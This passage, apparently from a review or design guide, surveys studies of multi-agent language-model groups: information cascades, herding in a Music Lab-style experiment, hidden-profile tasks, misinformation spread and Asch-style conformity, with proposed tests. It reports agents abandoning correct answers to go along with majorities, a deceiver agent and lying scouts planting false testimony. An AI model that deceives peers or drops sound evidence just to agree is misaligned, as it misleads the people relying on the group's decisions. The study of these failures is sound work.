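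Language models don't always have that tendency. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) gave nine models one piece of private evidence and the decisions of one to three advisers, all equally reliable. In a medical task with 66.7% reliability and an investment task with 70%, the models gave both kinds of evidence less weight than Bayes' rule prescribes. In a legal task with 55% reliability, they overweighted the advisers' decisions (more than 1.55, where 1 is the correct weight) and underweighted the private evidence (0.81). Each task used a different level of reliability, so the legal setting itself may explain some of the difference.

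Cascades get worse when agents trust others' choices more than their own equally good evidence. If each agent's evidence is right 55% of the time, eleven agents who speak in turn and reason correctly would reach the right answer about 57% of the time, compared with 63% if they voted privately. If they trust others' choices too much, the later agents all follow the first speaker, and the group is only as accurate as that speaker, or 50% if the speaker is guessing.

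Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models*, proved that a sequence of agents that weigh evidence correctly forms a cascade in finite time, even if the agents share a limited number of private observations. In each agent, a language model turns a text into a simple observation, and a separate program applies Bayes' rule and chooses an action. They also designed a controller that delays the cascade by deciding when agents reveal their observations and when they simply act. The theorem doesn't directly apply to models that read one another's arguments and answer without the separate program.

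The largest experiment so far is in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026). It follows the design of the 2006 Music Lab study, in which people chose among 48 unknown songs in nine separate online markets, or "worlds". In eight worlds they could see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song, and in one they couldn't. Since the worlds offered the same songs, differences in what became popular showed the effect of early choices.

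Hashemi and colleagues used 168,480 agents and 13 models, with only one model in each world. They generated 48 new songs, so that no model could know them from training, and presented them as titles and lyrics without sound. Each agent had an invented age, gender, country and musical taste. It picked four titles, read those lyrics and decided which of the four songs to recommend. Every model had 17 worlds:

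- One independent world, in which 1,440 agents saw no earlier recommendations.
- Eight worlds of 720 agents each, in which agents saw every song's current number of recommendations, with the titles in random order.
- Eight more worlds of 720 agents each, in which the list also put the most recommended songs first.

Songs have no right answer, so the independent world served as the measure of what the agents would choose for themselves. If qᵢ is a song's share of the recommendations there and pᵢ its share in a world with visible counts, the distance between the two worlds is

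D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), summed over all the songs.

The distance is zero when the shares are identical. Visible counts increased it for all 13 models. On average it was about nine times the human figure when the titles were in random order and four times when they were ranked. The outcomes also differed more between worlds with the same model and songs, as one would expect if early accidents decide what becomes popular.

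The first 30 agents in each world strongly influenced which songs later became popular. The table shows how closely the later popularity of songs correlated with those agents' choices and with choices in the independent world.

| Population | Counts only: first 30 | Counts only: independent | Ranked: first 30 | Ranked: independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.316 | 0.740 | 0.723 | 0.557 |
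| Five reasoning models | 0.878 | 0.738 | 0.882 | 0.689 |
| Eight other models | 0.866 | 0.487 | 0.932 | 0.336 |

The reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, stayed closer to their independent choices. Agents running on the same model have similar preferences anyway, so a high correlation with the first 30 agents doesn't prove herding by itself. Similar preferences may explain much of GPT-5's result in the ranked worlds, where the two correlations were 0.889 and 0.815, but they can't explain the result for the small model Gemma 3 4B, where the correlations were 0.998 and 0.118.

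People also recovered better from a bad start. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, the second half of the choices matched the independent ranking more closely than the first half. Among the language models, the match improved in some worlds and worsened in others, and in the ranked worlds the average change was close to zero. The models might still have recovered in longer runs.

The comparison with people is only approximate, because the people listened to different songs, chose how many to try, and downloaded songs instead of recommending them. People were also more inclined to pick songs near the top of a list, which may have inflated the human effect in the ranked worlds. The comparison between models is more reliable, since they all had the same task. More capable models generally strayed less from their independent choices, so current models may stray less than the ones tested.

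Part of the effect arose because agents could read only four songs. A popular title attracted more readers, and an agent couldn't recommend a song it hadn't read. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents read twelve songs, the effect shrank but didn't disappear. A deliberating group could have the same problem if agents choose which documents to open after seeing which ones earlier agents cited.

### Groups in which nobody has evidence

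A group may also reach agreement when there is no right answer. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025, published in PNAS in 2026), Flint, Aiello and colleagues had agents play a naming game. Two agents at a time each picked one of two words, gaining 100 points if the words matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its last five encounters, and the prompt did not mention a wider group. There are only 1,365 possible histories, counting the shorter ones at the start, so the researchers could record a model's word probabilities for every history and use them to simulate populations too large to run directly.

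With 24 agents, interaction changed the models' initial preferences in three ways. It could strengthen a preference that individual agents already had. It could also create a preference where they had none. For example, single GPT-4o agents were neutral between "White" and "African", but their groups settled on "African" more often than not, and the largest groups always did. It could also reverse a preference. Llama 3.1 agents with no history favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

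Larger groups were more predictable. In a small group, a few chance matches at the start could make either word win, but above a certain size the same word won every time. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. A designer who tests a group of three therefore can't assume that a group of thirty will tend toward the same word, and repeated agreement among thirty agents may come entirely from how the model responds to its history.

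Flint and colleagues rewarded agents for matching, but agents in a deliberating group normally get no such reward. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues that didn't offer one. One agent at a time saw everyone else's choice between two meaningless options and chose again. Most of the ten models tended to adopt the more popular option, and whole groups often settled on one. In this experiment, larger groups found it harder to agree. The estimated limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement with 1,000, far more than most deliberating groups have.

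*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured separately how strongly the majority influences an agent and how strongly the agent favors one option regardless of the majority. In groups of 20 to 500 agents, the majority's influence stayed the same or grew slightly as groups got larger, while the agents' own preference tended to weaken. Adding agents is therefore unlikely to protect a group against its early majority.

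### A test for order effects

To test a particular group, the designer first asks every agent for a private answer and stores it. The agents then discuss the same questions in several speaking orders, with the same evidence each time. Eleven agents can speak in almost 40 million orders, but eleven orders are enough for each agent to go first once, with the rest shuffled at random. Because a model can give different answers to an identical prompt, the designer should also run one order several times to measure that variation, and count only variation beyond it as an effect of order.

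Next, the designer repeats the test with the running tally hidden. Each agent's choice of supplier should be hidden too, since the others could add the choices up. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, the difference between the counts for the two options is all an agent needs to know about the earlier choices. The agents should still see the evidence that others quote.

If there is a cascade, the outcome will change with the speaking order and usually match the first speaker's answer. In the example with eleven reviews, the final choice would match the first speaker's 89% of the time, whereas any given agent would be on the winning side of a private vote only 69% of the time. For a real group, a designer can calculate the private-vote figure from the stored answers without knowing which are right. Ji's panel, in which the first speaker tended to sway the others, would probably show a similar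 gap between the two figures.

If the effect of order disappears when the choices are hidden, the visible choices were causing it. The agents may have treated them as evidence or yielded to a unanimous majority. If the effect remains, the order of the evidence is probably influencing the agents, for instance because they give more weight to what they read first. Shuffling the quoted evidence separately for each agent would test this. For groups that use a ranked list, Hashemi and colleagues suggest reversing it so that the least popular option comes first. An agent that prefers the top of the list will then pick unpopular options, while one that follows popularity will pick options further down.

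The outcome may also be the same in every order. If it matches the majority of the private answers, there is no sign of a cascade, but the agents may all share a bias that shuffling the speakers can't reveal. If it differs from the private majority, the discussion has changed the group's view, and interpreting the change requires questions with known answers. Higher accuracy than the private vote on those questions suggests that the agents pooled useful evidence or corrected one another, while lower accuracy points to a bias created by the interaction, like the ones in the naming game.

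When the answers are known, the designer can also compare accuracy by who spoke first. If the group does clearly worse when a particular agent opens the discussion, the others are trusting that agent more than its evidence deserves. Roughly 250 questions in each condition give an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 71% to 60%, so a test with twenty questions would probably miss it. Having that agent speak later should recover most of the lost accuracy, but having every agent give its first answer independently would also protect the group from weak first speakers that the test didn't identify.

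## Testing whether a group uses what its informed members know

Even if speaking order doesn't affect a group's answers, the group may be ignoring the one agent that has read the audit report. To check, a designer needs questions that the group can answer only by using what individual members know.

### Hidden profiles and the scores to compare

The social psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus devised such a test for groups of people in 1985. In a hidden profile, the facts that everyone knows favour a wrong option, and the right one appears only when the members pool the facts that each of them holds alone. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adapted the test for language models. In one of their tasks, four agents decide where to send people in an evacuation:

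| Fact | Who knows it |
|---|---|
| A bridge leads to West City, where hotels have supplies ready | All four agents |
| A tunnel leads to East Town, which offers shelter and volunteers | All four agents |
| A driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill, where the school is usable but lacks privacy | All four agents |
| A mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill | All four agents |
| The river is just below the bridge | Agent 1 |
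| A dam upstream is about to release water | Agent 2 |
| A supply truck was heading for the tunnel | Agent 3 |
| A massive fire blocks the supply truck | Agent 4 |

The facts that all four agents know make North Hill look like the worst choice. But agents 1 and 2 can tell that the bridge is about to flood if they combine their facts, and agents 3 and 4 can tell in the same way that a stranded truck has probably blocked the tunnel. That leaves only the driveway to North Hill. No agent knows which of its facts the others lack, and a private fact may not seem worth mentioning on its own. For example, an agent that knows the river is high has no reason to avoid the bridge unless it also learns about the dam.

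All four agents are informed, but one that withholds its fact and votes on the shared facts does as much harm as a guesser biased toward the wrong answer.

A group's score on such tasks is hard to interpret without two others. A single agent that receives all the facts shows how well the model does when nobody has to communicate. The vote on recorded private answers, described earlier, shows how well the group would do without discussion. It is an exposure-matched baseline, because the voters have the same evidence as the group. If F is the accuracy of the fully informed agent, V that of the vote and G that of the group after discussion, then

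(G − V) / (F − V)

is the share of the possible gain that discussion achieved. Without F, a low group score might only mean that the task is too hard for the model. Without V, a high group score might come from voting alone.

### How groups of language models score

Li and colleagues built HiddenBench, a test set of 65 tasks. They wrote three, adapted five from studies of people and had GPT-4.1 generate 200 more. They kept the 57 of these on which GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own facts. They then ran each of 15 models ten times per task. After discussion, 30.1% of the agents' answers were right on average, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Nearly all the tasks have three options, so picking at random would score about 33%.

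Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to groups of people. For these groups, the table uses members' individual accuracy before discussion instead of the baseline vote.

| Group | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, three tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1, three tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% | 31% |
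| Gemini-2.5-Pro, all 65 tasks | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% | 59% |

GPT-4.1 was better than people at using a complete set of facts but worse at assembling one. Of the 15 models, Gemini-2.5-Pro had the best-performing groups, while GPT-5-Nano gained nothing from discussion. People also have trouble assembling the facts, though less than the models do. A meta-analysis cited in *Consilience* (2026) found that human groups talked much more about facts they had in common than about facts only one member knew.

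The accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups on the three tasks stayed low with more discussion, at 10.8% after five rounds, 23.3% after fifteen and 13.3% after twenty. Telling one of the four agents to argue against the others raised the GPT-4.1 groups' accuracy from 23% to 49% but lowered that of Gemini-2.5-Flash groups from 89% to 31%. Larger groups gained less from discussion, which added 35 percentage points with three agents and less than one with seven. However, the tasks may explain part of this decline, because the groups of five or more had newly written ones, with only five for each size.

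The problem persists in newer models. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a similar test of the company's Claude models. Groups of four agents discussed scenarios such as hiring, investment and buying property, then voted between two options. Each model took part in 400 episodes. Groups running on Mythos 5, the best of the models tested, gave the hidden best option a majority about 85% of the time. The other models' groups did so only 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from a group that always agreed and picked its answer by coin toss. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time.

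Groups of Mythos 5 agents largely overcame the problem without a special procedure. Groups of the other models did badly even though those models scored almost perfectly alone, so a designer has to test the group itself.

### Trusting a lone witness but not a liar

Making agents more willing to believe a member who disagrees with the rest may help a group use what that member knows, but it can mislead the group if the member is lying, a danger shown by Anthropic's companion experiment. A listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, in a world it couldn't see. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5's accuracy on the routes stayed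 near 85%, while that of the Sonnet models, a smaller line of Claude models, fell to 62%.

Anthropic argues that a single setting for scepticism cannot fix both problems. A more trusting agent will listen to the member with the decisive fact but also to the liar, and a more suspicious one will dismiss them both. A short calculation supports this. Suppose that a group accepts any lone member's claim with probability t, and that a share h of such claims are true. The group then judges a claim correctly with probability

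ht + (1 − h)(1 − t).

If half of the claims are true, this is 50% for every value of t. If 70% are true, the group does best by accepting them all, which makes it right 70% of the time. To do better, it must tell true claims from false ones.

Mythos 5 did well in both experiments, so one model can have both abilities. The experiments also suggest how an agent might tell the two cases apart. A lying scout contradicts other scouts' reports about the same thing, whereas the agent that knows about the dam disputes only the conclusion that the others drew from their facts. An agent could therefore accept new facts that fit the existing ones, even if they overturn the favoured answer, and investigate when two members report incompatible facts. An agent following this rule would still accept a forged document on a subject that nobody else knows about.

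### What discussion adds when some agents are misinformed

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, used an exposure-matched baseline to measure how well groups cope with false documents. No agent tried to deceive the others, but some received a passage, written by a language model, that supported a wrong answer. The questions came from WinoGrande (choosing which of two words fits a gap in a sentence), ETHICS (judging whether an action is morally wrong) and Complex Web Questions, or CWQ (finding facts that take several steps to reach). The models were Llama-3.3, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B.

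Becker and colleagues first tested single agents. A false passage about the question's subject lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. Irrelevant passages and empty filler changed it by at most 6 points, except that GLM-4.7 lost 19 points on ETHICS when given false passages about other questions. An agent given a useless document is therefore usually about as accurate as one given nothing.

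In the main experiment, three agents discussed each question, and none, one, two or all of them had read the false passage. For the baseline, the researchers drew three independent answers from the same model, showing it the passage for the same number of answers, and took the majority.

With no misinformed agents, discussion and the baseline vote were about equally accurate. With one, discussion was never significantly better, and on ETHICS it was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models when the group voted at the end. The groups still did much better than a single misinformed agent, but only because the two agents without the passage could outvote the one that had read it. Discussion gave the misinformed agent a chance to persuade the other two.

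Discussion did help when two or three agents were misinformed. GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS gained on all three question sets, by up to 24 points over the baseline with voting and up to 29 with a consensus rule. Llama-3.3 gained on ETHICS, and on CWQ when all three agents were misinformed, but stayed 7 points below the baseline on WinoGrande. Even where discussion helped, it recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Groups in which every agent had read the false passage were still 16 to 45 points less accurate than one agent that had read nothing.

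Here the uninformed agents, those without the passage, were able to protect the group because the models already knew a good deal about the questions. Suppose that one agent is always wrong and two others are each independently right with probability q. The majority is then right with probability q², which is 72% if q is 0.85 but only 25% if the two are guessing at even odds, as in the supplier example.

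When agents disagreed, they were also no more likely to adopt a misinformed agent's answer than an uninformed agent's. The misinformed agent did more damage because it disagreed more often and sometimes spoke last. The group adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last and in at most 17% when it spoke first. This is partly because the consensus rule in this experiment took the last speaker's final answer as the group's.

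Becker and colleagues also gave some agents passages that supported the right answer, and this true evidence spread better than false evidence. On WinoGrande, giving the passage to one agent produced 48% to 81% of the gain from giving it to all three, while one misinformed agent caused 25% to 28% of the loss that three caused. On CWQ the corresponding ranges were 27% to 50% and 8% to 35%, and GLM-4.7 showed no advantage for the truth. These results are much more encouraging than those from hidden profiles, likely because the true passage supports the right answer by itself, so the agent that reads it knows what to argue for, and no shared facts support a different answer.

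The experiments probably overstate the harm from an average false document, because the groups received only passages that two other models had judged to be effective. On the two-option questions, the other passages did a third to a seventh as much damage. The comparison on CWQ may also be unfair to discussion because the baseline agents had a different system prompt. Llama-3.3 working alone scored 64% with that prompt and 53% with the discussion prompt. A baseline of this kind should use the same prompt as the discussion, as well as the same evidence.

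Any test of a deliberating group should still include the baseline, because it may be the better system. In these experiments the baseline used 900 to 4,800 tokens per question, while the discussions used 10,000 to 50,000.

Becker and colleagues also tested a one-sentence warning to the agents that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents were misinformed and the group voted, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points, and when the passage was true it caused no statistically significant drop. The agents could check the passages against their general knowledge, which is impossible for a private fact about a dam, so this result may not contradict Anthropic's argument, though it seems to. A drop of several points could also have gone unnoticed with only 98 to 183 questions per set. An added agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never raised accuracy,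 perhaps because the others had already stated their answers.

### When the best-placed agent leaves

Removing an agent from the discussion is another way to measure what it contributes. *When Truth Is Distributed*, the study in which one member of the group had the role of a deceiver, included such a test. Its 120 stories describe an object that moves several times. Each of five agents sees only some of the moves, but together they have enough information to work out where the object ends up. One key agent always sees the last move.

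Before the agents shared anything, no group had a majority for the true location. Every agent then had to submit written testimony, and once the agents had read it, 62% of the honest groups had such a majority. Three rounds of discussion raised the figure to 72.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from requiring all agents to write down their evidence before the discussion.

In the exit test, which used only GPT-5.5, the key agent submitted its testimony and then left without joining the discussion or voting. The researchers varied what it left behind:

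- When it left an empty placeholder, the other four still found the true location in 93 of the 120 stories, about as often as when it told the truth or stayed.
- When it left a false testimony, they found it in only 37.

The group did not need the key agent because another member had also seen the last move. Under the earlier definition of an informed agent, the key agent would be a duplicate, despite its excellent view. A designer can use the same test to decide whether an agent is worth including, by replacing its messages with a placeholder and checking whether accuracy falls.

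The falsehood remained in the discussion after its source was removed. In the last round, 273 statements from honest agents still mentioned the false testimony, and 197 accepted its conclusion. More than 90% of statements mentioned the true testimony, so the groups that failed had usually heard the right evidence and set it aside.

The study also took groups with a deceiver and added three observers who had seen none of the moves. These uninformed agents made the groups more cautious. When they joined the discussion, the number of groups in which a majority chose the false location fell by 90%, but fewer groups found the true one. Such agents are useful where a wrong answer is worse than no answer, but they can't supply missing evidence.

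### Facts never stated and facts stated but ignored

A group may fail because no agent mentions the decisive fact, or because one does and the others disregard it. Li and colleagues distinguished these causes by making every agent disclose everything it knew in its first message. On 18 HiddenBench tasks, this raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 3.7% to 92.6% and that of Gemini-2.5-Flash groups from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could evidently use the facts once they had them, so almost all of the loss came from agents not sharing what they knew.

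*Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stated only 1.7% of the private facts in full during ordinary HiddenBench discussions. The search for these facts relied on matching wording, so it missed paraphrases, and the prompt told agents to write only one or two sentences. Short messages do not fully explain the low rate, though. Li and colleagues raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 18 tasks to 80% with a procedure in which each agent shares one or two relevant facts per round and gives a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Agents asked for a two-sentence opinion give one, but they can fit the important facts into the same space when asked for facts instead.

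An agent may also be unable to tell which of its facts matter. In an experiment by Chu and Shen, one agent knew an error code and another held the manual listing what to do for each code. When messages were limited to 64 tokens, a fixed rule that sent as many manual entries as would fit led to the right answer in 74 of 100 cases. When the first agent sent its code before the other replied, all 100 answers were right. But agents don't always ask for what they need. With a smaller model, Gemma, the agent that knew the code failed to send it in 32 of 50 exchanges.

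Sometimes the format of agents' messages leaves out facts the group needs. Chu and Shen tested this with a longer version of the connector example, which added capacity and temperature requirements. When the agents reported only how likely a match seemed, the best formula for combining their estimates gave 44 right answers out of 60. When they shared the specifications, all 60 answers were right. A group that exchanges only answers and confidence scores may therefore fail even if every member is honest and well calibrated.

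Stating a fact doesn't guarantee that it has any effect. Pitre and colleagues mostly studied ordinary questions, not hidden profiles, and found that in 62% of failed discussions the agents kept a wrong interpretation of the problem even after a correction. Errors in using evidence were about as common in successful discussions (39%) as in failed ones (38%), but failures to recover from an error appeared in 37% of the successes and 94% of the failures. The real gap in recovery may be smaller, because the model that labelled the failed discussions had access to the outcome, while the one that labelled the successes did not. Early agreement seems to make agents less attentive. Members of groups that had agreed too soon were 2.8 times as likely to ignore a tool's result later as members of comparable groups that hadn't.

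Agents may also give a fact the wrong weight because of how many members mention it. Imel and colleagues wrote sets of 12 facts for choices such as which company should supply a hospital's scanners. In each set, five facts supported the right option, three favoured a rival and four were irrelevant. A model read all 12, each with a tag listing the agents who had stated it. When the tags listed one agent for each supporting fact and four for each of the rival's, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash chose correctly 73% of the time. Without the tags, it was right 97% of the time. The extra names were not independent confirmation, because the researchers had given the rival's facts to all four agents.

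Giving rare facts extra weight can help or hurt a group, depending on which option those facts support. Imel and colleagues also tested cases where the misleading facts were private. With two small open models, a summary that listed the rarest facts first gave 90% to 97% accuracy when the private facts supported the right option. Accuracy was only 18% to 40% when the private facts favoured the rival option and everyone knew the facts supporting the right one. A designer who tests only classic hidden profiles, where the private facts support the right option, could end up with a group that believes any lone dissenter.

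Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, built a mathematical model that includes both kinds of failure. When an agent disagrees with the majority it sees, it repeats the majority's answer with probability c and states its own otherwise. If it repeats the majority's answer, it also comes to hold that answer privately with probability a. Agents that see open disagreement may reconsider, and γ is the rate at which this corrects answers, minus the rate at which it spoils them. If nearly everyone is wrong at first, each round multiplies the small share of agents with the right answer by

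1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

The share grows only if (1 − c)γ > ca, that is, if c < γ/(γ + a). With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the group can recover if agents hide their disagreement less than about 55% of the time. If a is high and γ is low, the group may fail even if its members speak up fairly often, because they give way too easily and seldom learn from one another.

In Mansuri and colleagues' hidden profile task, groups did gain less from discussion the further they were above this threshold. Models that reason before answering hid their disagreement less than other models but adopted the majority's answer more readily, so they remained above the threshold. They also tended to share facts that supported their own answer and withhold those that contradicted it. Forcing agents to repeat the majority's answer nearly eliminated the gain from discussion, but forcing them to state their own answer increased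 the gain for only one of four models.

### Locating the failure in a particular group

A designer can find out which failure a group suffers from by adding one more score to the three already described. After the group has discussed a question, the designer lists the facts that anyone stated, without names or opinions, and gives the list to a fresh agent running on the same model. If S is that agent's accuracy, the whole distance between the vote and the fully informed agent divides into

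F − V = (F − S) + (S − G) + (G − V).

F − S is the loss from facts that nobody stated, S − G is the loss from facts that the group heard but didn't use properly, and G − V is the gain from discussion. Suppose that a fully informed agent is right 95% of the time (F), the fresh agent 50% (S), the group 40% (G) and the baseline vote 5% (V). The group then loses 45 points because facts went unstated and 10 because it used stated facts poorly, so a rule that makes agents list their evidence is likely to help more than one that makes them argue harder. S − G can be negative if members' opinions convey something that their stated facts don't.

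Making the list requires judging whether a message contains a given fact, since agents paraphrase. A language model can do this, with some human checking. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to label whether a group's shared record supported each of a set of facts, and its labels matched human annotators' labels 86% of the time.

Wan and colleagues also show why the final answer is an incomplete measure. They gave groups medical and disaster-response questions and scored both the answer and the record of facts that the group could reconstruct afterwards. When they divided wholly reliable facts among several agents, the answers were 7% to 12% less accurate than those of a model with all the facts, but the quality of the record fell by 34%. In groups with one misleading member, GPT-5 answered 86% of one set of medical questions correctly but scored only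 33% for its record, because many questions didn't depend on the missing or wrong facts. *The Deliberative Illusion* found that discussion itself erased up to 72% of the important facts.

In the supplier example, a group might choose the right company but forget that its warranty excludes repairs. The designer can catch this by asking a second question that depends on different facts from the same documents. The test set should also include cases in which the private facts mislead, and some in which one agent has a false document. These are needed because a group that simply sides with whoever disagrees may do as well on hidden profiles as one that distinguishes good evidence from bad.

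## Finding out why agents abandon correct answers

In the supplier example, the agent with the audit report may recommend the right company at first and then switch after reading four guesses. It may have mistaken the guesses for evidence, been persuaded by a bad argument, or gone along with the majority just to agree. The other agents also may not have influenced the switch, because language models often change an answer when simply asked again. Conformity means changing an answer because others hold a different one, without new evidence, so it covers only some of these cases. The remedies also differ, since hiding the guesses would not stop an agent from changing its answer on its own.

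### From Asch's lines to language models

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but on some trials seven to nine actors posing as participants first gave the same wrong answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) recounts that the real participants went along with the actors on about 32% of these trials, but on only 5.5% when one actor gave the right answer.

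*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) adapted the experiment for language models with BenchForm, a set of 3,299 multiple-choice questions that require reasoning. A model answers each question alone, then again after reading the answers of six scripted agents. In some runs, it also reads earlier rounds in which those agents were consistently right or wrong. The table shows how often a model that was right on its own switched to a wrong answer.

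| Model | Six wrong answers | Six wrong answers, after earlier right ones | Six right answers, after earlier wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

Weng and colleagues call all these figures conformity rates, but the last column counts cases where the model disagreed with the group. There the scripted agents gave the right answer, which was also the model's own, so a model that answered wrongly abandoned its own answer too, possibly because it had learned to distrust the group. The other columns count every wrong answer, including ones that no other agent gave. Weng and colleagues describe BenchForm as a necessary but not sufficient test for conformity.

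Soffer and colleagues used a stricter measure. They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly alone, showed it seven identical wrong answers, and counted only the cases in which it switched to that wrong answer. Twelve open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, switched 13.3% of the time on average across nine tasks, and 6.7% of the time when they reasoned step by step first. The smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, switched on 40.8% of questions, and no other model switched on more than 16.9%. Each model tended to switch more often on harder tasks. Larger models seemed to resist better mainly because they could solve more of the tasks.

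Current frontier models also yield when they have room for doubt. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) had six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, choose a word to complete a sentence. Each model faced the same choice 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that ten others had all picked a different word. Models chose the majority's word 49 percentage points more often than when alone if it was one they already used often, 30 points more often if it was a word of similar meaning that they had never used, and no more often if its meaning was very different. These sentences have no single right answer, so a shift is not necessarily an error. But a model that resists a majority's absurd answer may still follow one that is wrong but plausible, and the wrong supplier is usually a plausible choice.

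### Labels, allies and the wish to agree

Soffer and colleagues also told each model its own group and the group of each of the seven other agents. The groups were AI systems and humans, different families of models, or simply Blue and Green. In some runs one of the seven was an ally, an agent that gave the right answer. The table shows how often the models adopted the majority's wrong answer.

| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's own group | Ally from the other group |
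|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

These labels carry no information about who is right, but they strongly affected how often models yielded to a wrong majority. Models in Group Blue followed a wrong majority from Group Blue 16.4% of the time and one from Group Green 4.2% of the time. A correct ally from the other group even made models more likely to side with their own group's mistake. Humans were an exception among outsiders, with a human majority having about as much influence as an unlabelled one. Yielding rose to 19.6% when the majority was described as safety-aligned or safety-audited and fell to 6.2% when it was described as not aligned or not audited, although safety training has no bearing on a physics question. Step-by-step reasoning removed most of the differences between groups.

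Without labels, a single ally made no significant difference on average (14.1%, compared with 13.3%), whereas Asch's participants almost stopped conforming when they had one. An ally changes the split from seven against none to six against one, so the majority is still large but the dissenter is no longer alone. Asch's participants evidently cared about not being alone. The models with at least 27 billion parameters behaved more as if they were counting. They yielded on 7.1% of questions with no ally, 6.0% with one, 4.3% with two and 1.3% with three. Smaller models mostly kept giving the wrong answer until the allies were close to a majority.

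Following the majority can be reasonable, since seven equally reliable and independent answers would outweigh the model's own, and a model in these tests cannot tell that the other answers are scripted. The models go wrong by giving guesses the same weight as informed answers. Their sensitivity to labels could therefore be useful if the labels accurately described each agent's evidence.

Agents do seem to yield sometimes just for the sake of agreeing. Psychologists call it informational conformity when people treat others' answers as evidence, and normative conformity when they go along to avoid conflict or gain acceptance. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, designed tasks to separate the two and found signs of the normative kind in up to five of six models. According to *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), models conform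 more when their name is on the ballot, when the vote will count in a performance review, or when they will keep working with the same colleagues. None of these conditions changes the evidence, so a designer can measure the pressure to agree by comparing named and secret ballots.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* cites experiments in which training models to follow instructions reduced their conformity to peers, sharply for Gemma-2 and Llama-3. The models already tended to follow peers before this training, presumably because they had learned to from human writing. This is evidence against the common explanation that agents abandon correct answers because of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, which models can acquire when developers train them on people's ratings.

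### Comparisons that separate the causes

To find out what changed an agent's answer, a designer can record its first answer and then ask again under several conditions, each starting from that same answer:

- **The agent reconsiders alone.** Any changes come from the request itself or from chance variation in the model's output.
- **The agent sees the others' answers without reasons.** Additional changes towards those answers are a sign of conformity.
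- **The agent sees both answers and reasons.** Further changes reflect the arguments, or evidence quoted in them.
- **The agent sees reasoning about unrelated problems.** Changes here suggest that extra text alone unsettles it.

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran all of these except the unrelated text, using groups of five GPT-4o agents. They followed 5,200 individual answers to 1,040 questions that had divided the groups. The table sorts the changed answers by the least information needed to change them.

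| When the answer changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| On reconsidering alone | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Only after seeing the others' answers | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Only after seeing their reasons as well | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Another 143 answers followed other patterns, and 1,687 never changed. Agents gave up 913 right answers in the table, 452 of them without seeing anyone else's answer. Reconsidering alone also produced the largest net improvement, with 275 more corrections than new errors. Reasons led to 20 more errors than corrections, but that row includes only agents that had not changed their answers in response to anything else, so it does not show that reasons are harmful in general.

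Across all 5,200 answers, accuracy was 36.9% at first, 42.2% after agents reconsidered alone, 44.5% after they saw the others' answers and 45.9% after they also saw the reasons. But the exchange did not improve the group's decisions. On the full set of 4,900 questions, a majority vote was right 77.35% of the time whether agents reconsidered alone or read each other's reasons, and reading the reasons took 57% more tokens. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasons corrected the majority on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107.

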